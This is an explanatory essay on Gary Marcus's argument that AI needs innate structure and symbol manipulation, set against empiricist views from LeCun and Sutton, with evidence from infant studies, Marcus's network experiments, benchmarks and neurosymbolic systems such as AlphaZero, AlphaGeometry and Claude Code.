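# Nativism in AI: Gary Marcus's Case for Built-in Structure Against Learning from Data Alone

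## What does it mean to say that an AI needs innate structure?

Nativism in artificial intelligence (AI) is the view that a machine with human-like intelligence needs substantial structure before it learns anything, such as ways of representing objects, causes and variables. Empiricism is the opposing view that general learning mechanisms and experience can supply nearly all of that structure. Both terms come from an older argument about the human mind. In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, a slave boy with no schooling turns out to know some geometry, which Plato took as a sign that the knowledge was in him from the start. In the seventeenth century, John Locke compared the newborn mind to white paper that experience fills. Modern nativists include the linguist Noam Chomsky, who argued that children could not learn language as they do without an inborn device for acquiring it, and the developmental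 psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who holds that infants start out with a few systems for dealing with things like objects, agents and number. On the empiricist side, the cognitive scientist Jeff Elman trained small neural networks to pick up the patterns of language by predicting the next word.

Neural networks consist of layers of simple, connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, until the outputs fit the data. Deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, is the dominant method in AI, and its best-known nativist critic is Gary Marcus. Marcus was a professor of psychology at New York University (NYU). Joyner (2017) recounted in *NYU's Gary Marcus is an Artificial Intelligence Contrarian* that he also founded an AI start-up that Uber bought. Marcus's 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* set out most of the position he still defends.

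Everyone in this dispute accepts that both nature and nurture matter. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) grants that genes and experience work together, and he treats Chomsky's language acquisition device as a mechanism for learning. He uses "innate" to mean acquired independently of learning. In a machine, that covers anything the designers built in that training did not produce.

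### Innateness and symbols are separate claims

Marcus defends two claims that his readers often merge. The first is that some substantial structure must exist before learning starts. The second is that a mature mind must manipulate symbols, which means computing with explicit symbols and rules as algebra and ordinary computer programs do. In particular, it must perform operations over variables, such as "copy x". Anyone who has grasped this operation can apply it to a word they have never heard before, because the rule holds for every value of x.

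In his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus distinguishes the developmental question of how a system arises from the computational question of how it operates once developed. A network that learned to manipulate symbols would still combine networks with symbols, so he would call it a learned hybrid.

One can therefore believe in symbols without believing that they are innate. Marcus was answering roughly this position. In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, Browning and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, accept that human-like AI has to manipulate symbols but expect networks to learn the skill from examples. They give a similar account of people, in which our ancestors invented symbols to communicate and each child learns them from the surrounding culture. One can also believe in innate structure without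 symbols. A designer can build an assumption about space into a network's wiring without writing down a rule, and LeCun's own proposed architecture includes a module, unchanged by training, that computes how uncomfortable the agent is.

Marcus claims less about the innateness of symbols than his critics suggest. Browning and LeCun attribute to him the view that a system lacking symbol manipulation at the start will never have it. He replied that it could of course be learned, but that either symbol manipulation itself or some undiscovered "something else" that makes it learnable is innate. He also made the testable claim that the deep learning systems of 2022 neither started with reliable symbol manipulation nor acquired it. His fallback claim, that something must be innate, is very unlikely to be wrong, but it has little content until someone specifies what is innate.

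### Why the starting point cannot be empty

To make the question more exact, Marcus writes cognition as a function of four variables:

cognition = f(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, such as a procedure for adjusting weights, and *r* for innate representational formats, the forms in which a system can hold information, such as a grid or a branching tree. Innate knowledge, such as the rules of a game, is *k*, and experience is *e*. A true blank slate would set *r* and *k* to zero, reduce *a* to some minimal learning rule and leave the rest to *e*. The formula is more a checklist than mathematics, because nobody has units for these quantities and the categories overlap. Marcus himself, for example, counts the tree search in DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero partly under *a* and partly under *r*.

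Even so, *a* and *r* cannot be zero, because any set of examples fits many possible rules. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) give a small example. A learner is told that the string "1, 2 → 3" is valid and asked for another. One learner might treat the symbols as positions on the number line and offer "3, 4 → 5", while another might offer "3, 4 → 3" because it shares more characters with the original. Both answers fit the data, so the choice between them depends on the learner's prior (also called an inductive bias), meaning any built-in assumption that makes it favour some generalisations over others.

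David Wolpert's No Free Lunch theorem of 1996 generalizes this point. All learning algorithms do no better than guessing on unseen cases when their performance is averaged over every pattern those cases could follow. A learner beats guessing only when its assumptions suit the problem, so *a* cannot be zero. For *r*, Marcus relies on a 1992 paper by Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat on the bias/variance dilemma. A learner with very few assumptions can fit almost anything, so its answers vary with the particular sample it sees, and it needs enormous amounts of data before they become stable. A learner with strong assumptions needs less data, but its answers will be wrong if those assumptions are false.

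These results rule out only a literal blank slate. A mild preference for smooth functions is enough to satisfy them, and neither result implies that a learner needs a concept of an object or a cause. Empiricists accept them too. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss the same theorem, which LeCun cites as a reason why no intelligence can be completely general. Nativists and empiricists still disagree about how much structure to build in, and what kind.

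It is difficult to tell from a network's design how much innate structure it has. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), part of an exchange about language models and linguistics, distinguishes hard limits on what a network can represent from soft constraints, which make some of the representable solutions easier to reach than others. In large networks, the soft constraints matter more. A network that could represent almost any pattern may still be strongly biased toward some patterns, and its designers may not have chosen those biases deliberately.

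Convolution is the standard example of a prior that designers deliberately chose. Suppose a network has to find cats in 100-by-100 images. If every unit in its first layer connects to every pixel, each unit has 10,000 weights to learn, and what the network learns about an ear in the top left corner does not help it with an ear in the bottom right. A convolutional network instead applies the same small filter, of perhaps 25 weights, at every position. This builds in the assumption that an object stays the same when it moves across the image. LeCun developed the technique, and Marcus likes to quote LeCun's 1989 paper, which concluded that "generalization goes up" as the amount of built-in knowledge goes up.

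### The NYU debate of October 2017

Marcus and LeCun argued the matter in public on 5 October 2017, with the philosopher David Chalmers as moderator. The announcement, NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness' *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?*, described the two sides as general mechanisms for learning from the environment against "innate domain-specific machinery". Marcus proposed ten things that an AI might need from the start:

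- representations of objects
- structured, algebraic representations
- operations over variables
- a distinction between types and tokens (dogs in general and this dog)
- a capacity to represent sets, places, paths, obstacles and individuals that persist over time
- a way to represent affordances, that is, what one can do with an object
- spatiotemporal contiguity
- causality
- translational invariance, the assumption that convolution builds in
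- a capacity to weigh costs against benefits

The algebraic items on the list come from *The Algebraic Mind*, and the more conceptual ones come from Spelke's work on infants. Marcus later thought the list was too short and called time a "glaring omission". The list also combines his two claims. Operations over variables are part of his case for symbols, but a system could have translational invariance without containing any symbols.

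According to Marcus, Chalmers pressed LeCun on the list, and LeCun answered that none of the ten needed to be innate. In a later open letter to LeCun, Marcus recalls a broader claim, that AI needed no innate structure at all. Either answer seems odd, since LeCun made translational invariance a standard part of machine vision. His reasons are clearer from a discussion with Christopher Manning, a specialist in language processing, at Stanford four months after the exchange with Chalmers. Abigail See (2018), who moderated the discussion, reports that LeCun called structure a "necessary evil". He argued that built-in assumptions are always wrong for some of the data, and he guessed that convolutional networks might be obsolete within ten years. A similar network without the constraint would do just as well but take longer to train, he said, and he pointed to the brain, which has no convolution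 wired in and still learns the edge detectors that a convolutional network learns.

Manning thought structure was a "necessary good" because it lets a system learn more from less data and at a higher level of abstraction. He also admitted that designers often guess wrong about which structure to build in. For example, language is recursive, with phrases nested inside phrases, but networks with built-in recursion had produced mixed results.

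LeCun's forecast about convolution has held up fairly well. Griffiths and colleagues note that the transformer, a network design that does not depend on convolution, has driven progress in vision as well as language. LeCun's brain example is weaker. Marcus points to evidence that genes assemble a detailed first draft of the brain before experience begins, so a brain without convolution may still have plenty of other innate wiring.

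Much of the disagreement is about what "need" means. LeCun was saying that a system could work without the ten items, given better learning methods and more training. For much of his argument, Marcus says that a system with the right starting point learns far more efficiently. Both claims can be true. If built-in structure mainly reduces the amount of training required, its value depends on the cost of training, which has fallen for decades.

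### The bitter lesson

The strongest case for empiricism in AI starts from the falling cost of computation. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), looked back over 70 years of research and found a recurring pattern. Researchers build their knowledge of a subject into a program, the program improves, progress stalls, and then a simpler method that exploits cheaper computation overtakes it. In chess, massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. The same pattern played out in Go twenty years later. In a speech recognition contest of the 1970s, statistical models beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Vision researchers abandoned their hand-designed edge finders. Sutton concluded that designers should stop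 building in ways to think about "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries" and build in only the methods that can discover such things. He comes close to rejecting every item on Marcus's list.

Sutton still held this view in late 2025, when he told Nature that adding a more hand-crafted symbolic element to today's AI is "probably a mistake", in an article Scientific American reprinted as *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* In a May 2026 lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covered in The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he said he wants an agent whose mind "contains nothing specific to the world", with a core design of perhaps five pages of code. He added an argument that does not depend on history. He argued that the world is vastly bigger than any agent and contains other minds as complex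 as the agent's own, so no designer can supply all the necessary abstractions in advance, and the agent has to form them while it acts. He showed a video of a baby going from toy to toy, setting itself one small problem after another, and remarked that nobody could have built all those problems in.

The historical record is impressive, but most of Sutton's cases concern expert knowledge of one field, such as chess strategy or phonetics. Marcus's list covers much more general notions, so the failure of hand-coded phonetics is weak evidence that a built-in notion of an object would fail too. Sutton himself says that modern vision networks keep convolution "and certain kinds of invariances", and designers also build in search and learning. In Marcus's terms, Sutton wants a powerful *a* with almost no *r* or *k*, which is still far from an empty start. Sutton acknowledged at MIT that he cannot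 yet show his own design working at large scale, because reliable continual learning remains unsolved.

Large language models (LLMs), the networks trained to predict text that underlie systems such as GPT and Claude, only partly fit the bitter lesson. The Tech's report on the MIT lecture describes them as both an example and a counterexample because they scale with computation but draw on human knowledge through their training text. ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* suggests that they work because of the scale of human data, and not just computation. But the model gets this knowledge through training, so it falls under *e* in Marcus's formula. LLMs are therefore rather good evidence that a system can learn without much innate knowledge, though they are poor evidence that it can do so without human knowledge.

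Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, gave Marcus a narrower objection by email. He wrote that most people in the field find symbolic rules "too heavy-handed" as a way to incorporate prior knowledge. In this view, such rules are very useful in engineering but do not amount to a plausible theory of general intelligence. The objection applies to hand-written rules but not to other priors, such as convolution. Marcus mainly responded by asking how such a view could fit the evidence from biology and psychology. He has also called the field's taste for simplicity "a form of physics envy" in a Science article that the Association for Psychological Science excerpted.

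### What infants and animals can show

The evidence for innate structure in humans and other animals is substantial. Marcus cites studies in which newborns tell speech from closely matched artificial sounds, fetuses late in pregnancy distinguish upright from inverted face-like patterns, and newborn chicks recognise faces. In his own study, infants learned abstract rules from two minutes of artificial speech. Some animals walk within moments of birth, and a baby ibex can clamber down a mountainside soon after. Spelke proposes in her theory of core knowledge that infants start with a few systems. In an email to Marcus, she counted at least six: objects and their motions; agents and their intentions; social beings and how they engage with one another; approximate number; the geometry of places; and the geometry of shapes. She doubts there are many more, since an infant with too many would struggle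 to work out which to use.

Empiricists think the same infants are learning. LeCun points out that most six-month-olds don't yet understand that unsupported objects fall, but by ten months they do. In between, they throw toys off their highchairs and watch, which he regards as experimenting. So infants may well learn about gravity. But to notice that a toy fell, an infant must already be tracking it as one lasting thing, and Spelke's claim is about that ability. She finds it hard to see how abstractions like *object* or *place* could arise from associations alone.

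Even if nativists are right about infants, machines may not need the same innate structure. Marcus calls this an open empirical question. Infants show that a mind with such a start can reach human intelligence on a modest amount of experience, but not that this is the only way. Animals also have a reason for innateness that many machines lack. As Marcus says, an ibex that had to learn its footing by trial and error would risk its life at each lesson. A network in a simulator can fall a million times, and the only cost is electricity. The argument from danger therefore applies much better to robots in the physical world than to a program that trains on text.

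The two routes are easiest to compare in language. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) argues, in Elman's tradition, that a general-purpose network, a simple rule for reducing prediction error and a body of text are enough. The recipe also includes an architecture that can track long-distance associations, which is part of *r*. A nativist reply, *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), cites experiments in which language models learned reversed and partly reversed languages without trouble, and concludes that the models lack humans' innate biases for language. Both papers could be right. Those biases may explain how a child learns language from roughly 10 to 100 million words, the range that Griffiths and colleagues report, while a model without them learns from trillions. If so, the infant evidence bears mainly on how much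 data a machine will need, and much less on what it can eventually do.

Some empiricists reply that evolution is itself a kind of learning on a longer timescale, so even innate structure comes from experience. Marcus thinks this is one of the weakest replies he has heard. If "learning" covers every change over time, he says, it covers everything that Plato and Locke disagreed about, and one might as well say that rock formations learn. Evolution builds creatures that have prior knowledge, and the individual creature still starts life with it.

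His answer is convincing as a point about words, but it does not address a more practical version of the rejoinder, which is that a long, general training process may do for a machine what evolution did for animals, without a designer deciding what to build in. Griffiths and colleagues offer some support for this. They argue that pretraining, the long first phase of learning from a very large body of data, can give a network biases towards rule-like behaviour that a freshly initialised network lacks, and that researchers once thought required explicit symbols. These biases are not innate, since the network acquires them in training, but they still act as a prior when it learns its next task.

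## Why did Marcus expect learning from data alone to fall short, and how has that held up?

Marcus's case against learning from data alone goes back to a very small experiment he ran in 1997 and recounts in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). He trained three-layer neural networks to copy numbers, which meant learning the identity function, f(x) = x. He wrote each number in binary digits (bits), with one input unit and one output unit per bit, so the number 7 switched on the units for 4, 2 and 1. He trained the networks only on even numbers, then tested them on both even and odd ones. They copied the even numbers they had seen and some they had not, but they failed on all the odd numbers, producing 14 when given 15, for example.

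### How a network turns 15 into 14

Four bits are enough to see what went wrong. The last bit is worth 1, so it is 0 in every even number.

| Number | Input | In the training set? | Output after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0010 | yes | 0010 |
| 12 | 1100 | yes | 1100 |
| 6 | 0110 | no | 0110 |
| 15 | 1111 | no | 1110, which is 14 |

Backpropagation, the standard training method, adjusts each weight after an example according to a simple product:

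change in weight = learning rate × error signal × input

The last input is 0 in every training example, so the product is always 0 and the weights leading out of that unit keep their random starting values. The last output unit learns that its correct answer is always 0. When the input is 15, the first three outputs switch on correctly, but the last one stays off. Adding more hidden units or layers did not help.

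The answer 14 is logically defensible because, as Marcus points out in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), even-number examples fit the rule "x if x is even, otherwise x − 1" just as well as they fit the identity function. But people don't generalise that way. Marcus gives a similar puzzle in *Relations between Variables* (2003), a chapter from a later printing of *The Algebraic Mind*. The strings 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000 each map to themselves, and the people he asked said that 1111 would too, although they had never seen a 1 in the last place. They assumed that one rule covers every digit, whereas the network learns each output digit separately.

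A designer can build in the human assumption by making all the bits share one copy rule:

output_i = g(w · x_i + b)

Here *g* is the unit's response function, and the weight *w* and the constant *b* are the same for every bit *i*. Training on the first three bits therefore also teaches the network to copy the last one. Convolution shares weights across positions in an image in the same way. Another solution is to represent the whole number by the activity of a single unit, so that a weight of 1 copies any number. But a simple network of this kind can represent little besides straight-line functions, as *Relations between Variables* explains, and it could never learn arbitrary pairings like those in a phone book. Marcus says that such networks implement a rule over variables rather than eliminate it.

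Marcus uses "training space" for the region around the training examples where a network generalises well. The 16 possible four-bit inputs form the corners of a four-dimensional cube, and the eight even numbers all lie on one face of it. The network could generalise to corners of that face missing from its training examples, such as 6 and 14, but not to the odd numbers, which all lie off it. The same network could have copied odd numbers with the right weights, so Marcus's claim is only about which weights training will find.

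### The infants and the rival networks

Marcus next looked for the human assumption in infants. In a 1999 study in *Science*, he and three colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of three-syllable "sentences" in a made-up language. Some infants heard an ABA pattern, such as "ga ti ga", and others heard an ABB pattern, such as "ga ti ti". They then played sentences made entirely of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", from a speaker behind a flashing light, and timed how long each infant looked at the light.

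The infants looked for an average of 9.0 seconds when a sentence broke the pattern they had heard and 6.3 seconds when it followed it, and 15 of the 16 showed this preference. Because the test syllables were new, infants could not have relied on how often one syllable had followed another. A second experiment ruled out a cue from voiced and unvoiced consonants, and 15 of 16 infants again preferred the unfamiliar pattern. The third compared AAB with ABB, which both contain a doubled syllable, and all 16 infants preferred the unfamiliar pattern. Elman's prediction network, a simple recurrent network, could not tell the patterns apart in new syllables. Like the last bit in the copying task, the new syllables depended on weights that training had not adjusted.

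Connectionists, who explain the mind in terms of such networks, responded with about a dozen models of their own. *A review of computational models of basic rule learning* (Alhama and Zuidema, 2019) covers these models and Marcus's objections to them. Mark Seidenberg and Elman first trained a network on 120 syllables to report whether each one matched the one before. After further training on ABA and ABB sentences, it gave new ABA sentences scores near 0 and new ABB sentences scores of 0.62 and 0.85. Marcus objected that the training signal itself followed a symbolic rule, "if X equals Y then 1, else 0". Seidenberg and Elman replied that using a rule to produce the training signal does not put a rule in the network. Gerry Altmann and Zoltán Dienes froze some of their network's weights after training and let the rest keep learning during the test, but their model needed several passes through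 each test item. Other researchers built in a repetition detector, and Marcus readily accepted one of those models as a way of implementing variables.

Alhama and Zuidema consider the dispute unsettled after twenty years. The models show fairly clearly that a network can learn these patterns once it has information about which syllables are the same. They provide much less evidence about where an infant gets that information. Some connectionists suggested that auditory perception detects sameness, and that infants then learn the patterns through ordinary statistical learning. That seems plausible, but a built-in sameness detector is also innate structure, though a modest form of it.

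The study is better evidence for abstract rules than for innate ones, since a seven-month-old has already heard a great deal of speech. Marcus cites later work suggesting that newborns can do something similar. In his own follow-up experiments, however, infants learned the patterns from speech, but learned them from tones or animal sounds only after hearing them in speech. This complicates his case, because a general mechanism for manipulating variables should work on any kind of sound.

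### The ten challenges of 2018

Twenty years after the copying experiment, deep learning had transformed speech recognition and computer vision. Marcus argued that the same problem remained and listed ten challenges facing deep learning at the time.

| Challenge | His example or reason |
|---|---|
| Needs too much data | A person learns "schmister" (a sister aged between 10 and 21) from one definition |
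| Transfers poorly to new situations | A program that had mastered the game Breakout failed when researchers changed the paddle's height |
| Has no natural way to handle hierarchy | Networks treated a sentence as a string of words, without clauses inside clauses |
| Struggles with open-ended inference | "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary" |
| Is opaque | Millions of parameters carry no labels that a person can read |
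| Makes little use of prior knowledge | A network learned about falling towers from pixels, without Newton's laws |
| Does not separate causation from correlation | Height and vocabulary rise together in children |
| Presumes a stable world | Google Flu Trends missed the peak of the 2013 flu season |
| Cannot be fully trusted | An image classifier took a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle |
| Is hard to engineer with | Engineers cannot guarantee how a component will behave on new data |

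Marcus traced many of these problems to networks' failure to generalise beyond the space of their training examples. These included their need for large amounts of data, how easily they are fooled, and their trouble with inference and transfer. In one of his examples, Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to passages in a reading test, and the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. But poor generalisation doesn't explain every problem on his list, since a network could generalise perfectly and still be opaque.

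Marcus proposed keeping deep learning as "one tool among many". He wanted researchers to combine it with symbolic systems, borrow ideas from developmental psychology and set harder tests, such as answering open-ended questions about any given video. He was also interested in systems that set their own goals, as his daughter did when she climbed through the back of a chair.

Critics replied within days. Tom Dietterich called the paper a "disappointing article". According to Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018), he argued that deep learning "learns representations as well as mappings" and that it translated languages better than anything symbolic AI had produced. He saw it as a new style of programming whose reusable parts the field was still working out. LeCun agreed with Dietterich, said Marcus had made "exactly zero" valuable recommendations, and suggested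 that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, in which people label the training examples.

Some readers also thought Marcus wanted to scrap deep learning. The Next Web's *That's not how any of this works* (2018) wrongly described the paper that way, although the article also quoted a tweet from the previous September in which Marcus wrote that "we need to start over". He answered in Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* that deep learning is a "terrific tool" for some problems, especially perceptual ones, and that his own company had used it.

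LeCun's point about supervised learning turned out to be the most important of these replies. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word, which is already in the text, so nobody has to label it. The judgement in Marcus's paper that has aged worst concerns the video version of this idea, in which a network predicts the next frame. He saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference".

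### Which challenges remain in 2026

Open-ended inference is no longer a general weakness. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) begins with recent achievements of AI, including gold-medal performance at the world finals of a programming contest and formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Some of these systems use symbolic tools as well as neural networks, but they all do more than sort inputs into a fixed set of categories, which is how Marcus characterised most deep learning in 2018. Current chatbots also easily answer his commonsense questions about whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether a pin stuck into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. As far as he knew at the time, nobody had even tried to tackle such questions with deep learning.

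Stronger versions of the critique have held up even worse. In *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks*, Tsimenidis (2020) called the failure of networks to extrapolate "absolute" and said that a phrase like "John is father to Mary" was meaningless to them.

This is partly because the training space has become enormous. A language model splits an unfamiliar word into fragments that occur throughout its training text, so its input rarely contains anything as new as the last bit was to Marcus's networks. The model can also use a definition of "schmister" given in the prompt, without any change to its weights. Deep learning therefore now has a mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition, which Marcus wrote in 2018 that it lacked.

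Models now need even more data, and they acquire their flexibility from far more text than any child hears. They are also still opaque, although researchers can now trace how a model carries out some tasks. Models depend less on the world staying the same, because they can read new information in their prompts, but lasting learning after deployment is still the unsolved problem that Sutton acknowledged at MIT.

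Reliability is the challenge with the best recent measurements. Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers gave credit only for consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the average for those five fell to 85.8%, and weaker models did far worse. Some of this drop is expected, since a model that is right 97% of the time gets four independent tries in a row right only 89% of the time. The same compounding makes reliability important in practice, because a long automated task contains many steps that all have to go right.

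These scores understate how reliable models are on easy questions in general, because every family grew from a question that at least one of five models had already got wrong. They are also weak evidence about causal reasoning, which only two families cover. More importantly, the failures don't closely resemble f(15) = 14. Marcus's networks got odd numbers wrong every time he ran the experiment. The top five models could solve every family given four tries, so they had the ability but used it inconsistently. Of the remaining errors, 73% involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than with text. Marcus was right to expect networks to remain hard to trust, but the training space explains only part of the problem.

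Unlike *Humanity's First Exam*, which has right answers, *CogGym* (2026) uses published psychology experiments to test whether models make the same judgements as people. This bears more directly on the models' priors. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to succeed and fail on the same experiments, and their judgements were more confident and less varied than people's. Both remained far below the human ceiling. *CogGym* attributes the gap to inductive limitations that the models share. This supports Marcus's view that networks generalise differently from people, though it doesn't show that they generalise worse, since human judgements can be wrong too.

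### Can a network learn what Marcus wanted built in?

The most direct challenge to nativism comes from networks that learn something like variables in training. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer to give the value of one variable in short programs with lines such as "a = 7" and "b = a". At first the network did little more than guess numbers. Then it relied on a shortcut that favoured values from the early lines. Finally it developed a general method, which no one had programmed in, for following the chain from one variable to the next.

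In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reported a related mechanism in large language models. They used the same ABA and ABB patterns as the infant study. Some components in the early layers turn each item into an abstract marker for its role in the pattern. Later components predict which role comes next, and others retrieve the item that fills it. This is close to an operation over variables, and the models learned it from text.

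LeCun and Browning would expect this. A nativist can reply that a transformer is hardly a blank slate. It applies the same weights at every position and has a built-in way to move information between positions, which is much like the shared copy rule that the networks Marcus tested lacked. I think both sides deserve some credit, because the architecture makes copying easy and the model learns what to copy through training.

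 That leaves some of the structure to the designers, but far less than the ten items on Marcus's list.

Training can also be designed to supply a prior. In 2017 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni found that recurrent networks "fail spectacularly" when they had to combine familiar parts in new ways, and Marcus used the result as evidence. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni gave a standard transformer practice on a long series of small made-up languages, each with its own word meanings, and it learned how to learn such languages. Given a new one, it combined the words correctly about as often as people did, roughly four times in five. It still failed on kinds of generalisation it had not practised, such as producing longer sequences than before.

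In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) began with an explicit prior over formal languages. They generated many languages from it and trained a network to learn each one from a few examples, adjusting the network's starting weights until they encoded the prior. The network could then learn a new formal language from very little data. It could also learn from ordinary English, though the prior gave it only a small advantage there. A prior acquired this way is not innate in Marcus's sense, and neither are the biases that come from pretraining. But the researchers chose the practice languages to teach a particular skill, so they built their design into the training data instead of the network's architecture.

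A good prior should help most by reducing the amount of data a learner needs. In the BabyLM challenge, a contest first held in 2023, entrants train language models on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child might hear. The best early entries did surprisingly well on tests of grammar, which weakens the claim that learning grammar requires a lot of built-in structure. But they did not acquire anything like a child's general understanding. This gap may be due to a lack of the right experience as much as a lack of the right innate structure, since a child also sees, handles objects and talks with people who respond.

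## Do today's strongest AI systems rely on built-in symbolic machinery?

Marcus also argues from how engineers build the systems that work best. Many are neurosymbolic, meaning that they combine neural networks with symbol manipulation. Neural networks handle messy input such as photographs and everyday language well, while symbolic programs follow their rules exactly and leave steps that people can check. Scientific American describes a hybrid by Jiayuan Mao, an MIT-trained researcher. A neural network recognises the objects in a scene, and a symbolic program then answers questions about them, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. Mao says a pure network would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy. Her hybrid needs a tenth as many, and it reaches 92% with a hundredth as many.

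There are many other ways to combine neural networks with symbolic programs. A symbolic program can generate training data for a network, a network can guide a symbolic search, or a language model can hand a calculation to a Python program. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, call the field a "broad church". The term "neuro-symbolic" covers so many systems that applying it to one does little to establish whether the symbolic part is innate. Designers may have built that part in, as a nativist would expect, or the system may have learned it in training.

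| System | Built in | Learned | Symbolic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (2017) | Tree search, game rules, board layout, convolution | Which moves look promising and who is likely to win | Tree search and rules |
| AlphaGeometry (2024) | A deduction engine and a formal language for geometry | Which extra points and lines to draw | The engine and its language |
| Claude Code (2025) | A harness with tools, permissions and memory | How to read, plan and write software | The harness, and the programs the model runs |
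| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | A network design that OpenAI has not fully described | How to work out unfamiliar games | Notes and tools that the model writes itself |

### AlphaZero and the rules of the game

In October 2017, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a paper on AlphaGo Zero, a Go program trained without any human games. The paper was titled "Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge", and DeepMind wrote in the abstract that the program started "tabula rasa", or from a blank slate. Two months later, DeepMind extended the method to chess and shogi with AlphaZero.

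AlphaZero's network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Tree search uses the probabilities to decide which lines of play to explore, applies the rules of the game to work out where each line leads, and uses the estimates to judge the resulting positions. The program then favours the moves it explored most. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the results of the search and its estimates closer to the final scores. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats over millions of games.

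Marcus objected that very little of this apparatus came from learning. DeepMind's programmers supplied the tree search, the rules and the layout of the board. They chose convolutional layers to suit Go, and in AlphaGo Zero they added a procedure that exploited the board's symmetry under rotation and reflection. One of the paper's authors, Fan Hui, had been European Go champion four times. Marcus also compared the program with an earlier DeepMind system for Atari video games, which had only the pixels, the score and the joystick moves. He could only guess that the Atari system would have failed at Go, but he concluded that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to the extra innate structure.

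DeepMind's next program, MuZero, was a better test in 2019 because it had no built-in rules with which to look ahead. It learned a model that predicted only what it needed for planning, which was the rewards, the promising moves and the likely winner. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari games. DeepMind still told MuZero which moves were legal in the current position, showed it the board as a grid, and kept the tree search. More search made MuZero stronger at Go, but the trained network played Atari games well with very little searching.

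So the rules on Marcus's list turned out to be learnable, but tree search stayed built in. He was right that "tabula rasa" was a poor description. However, tree search is useful for almost any problem with moves and consequences, and Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" names search and learning as the two general methods that designers should build in. AlphaZero's success therefore supports only a weak form of nativism, which Sutton could accept. It doesn't show whether a machine needs an innate concept of an object or a cause.

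### Networks that propose and programs that check

In AlphaGeometry, which DeepMind published in January 2024, the symbolic part contains much more knowledge of its subject. A deduction engine starts with the facts in a geometry problem and applies rules until it can draw no new conclusions. Many proofs require adding something to the original diagram. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles, one can draw a line from the top corner to the midpoint of the base, which splits the triangle into matching halves. The engine has no good way to choose among the countless lines it could add, so a language model suggests one and the engine applies its rules again.

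DeepMind tested how much each part contributed. On 30 olympiad problems, the symbolic engine alone solved 14. It solved 18 with hand-written rules about what to draw, and 25 with the trained language model instead. DeepMind had also used symbolic deduction to generate the model's training examples, so the learned part depended heavily on the built-in one.

AlphaProof works in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A network proposes steps, Lean checks them, and reinforcement learning rewards the network for proofs that pass. In July 2024, after people translated the problems into formal languages, AlphaProof and a newer version of AlphaGeometry solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six new problems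 in ordinary prose, without a proof checker.

AI systems now prove conjectures that had been open for decades. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. In November, the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported that about 45% of them came with proof code that a computer can check.

The checker's role has therefore changed. In AlphaProof, it supplied the training signal, and a proof counted only if the checker accepted it. The olympiad results of 2025 showed that a model can find difficult proofs without a checker, but a checker remains the best way to find out whether a long proof is correct. Lean is built-in symbolic machinery, but a language model doesn't acquire an innate proof checker by using it, any more than a mathematician does when she checks her work with it.

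### Claude Code and its 3,167 lines

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for writing software with its Claude models. In March 2026, a routine update accidentally included a debugging file that exposed the tool's source code, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). The following month, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus cited the code as a "massive vindication". He described a file called print.ts as the product's central kernel, with 3,167 lines, 486 branch points and 12 levels of nested if–then rules. He argued that Anthropic had turned to classical symbolic AI because a pure language model was too erratic, and that Claude Code was better because it was neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

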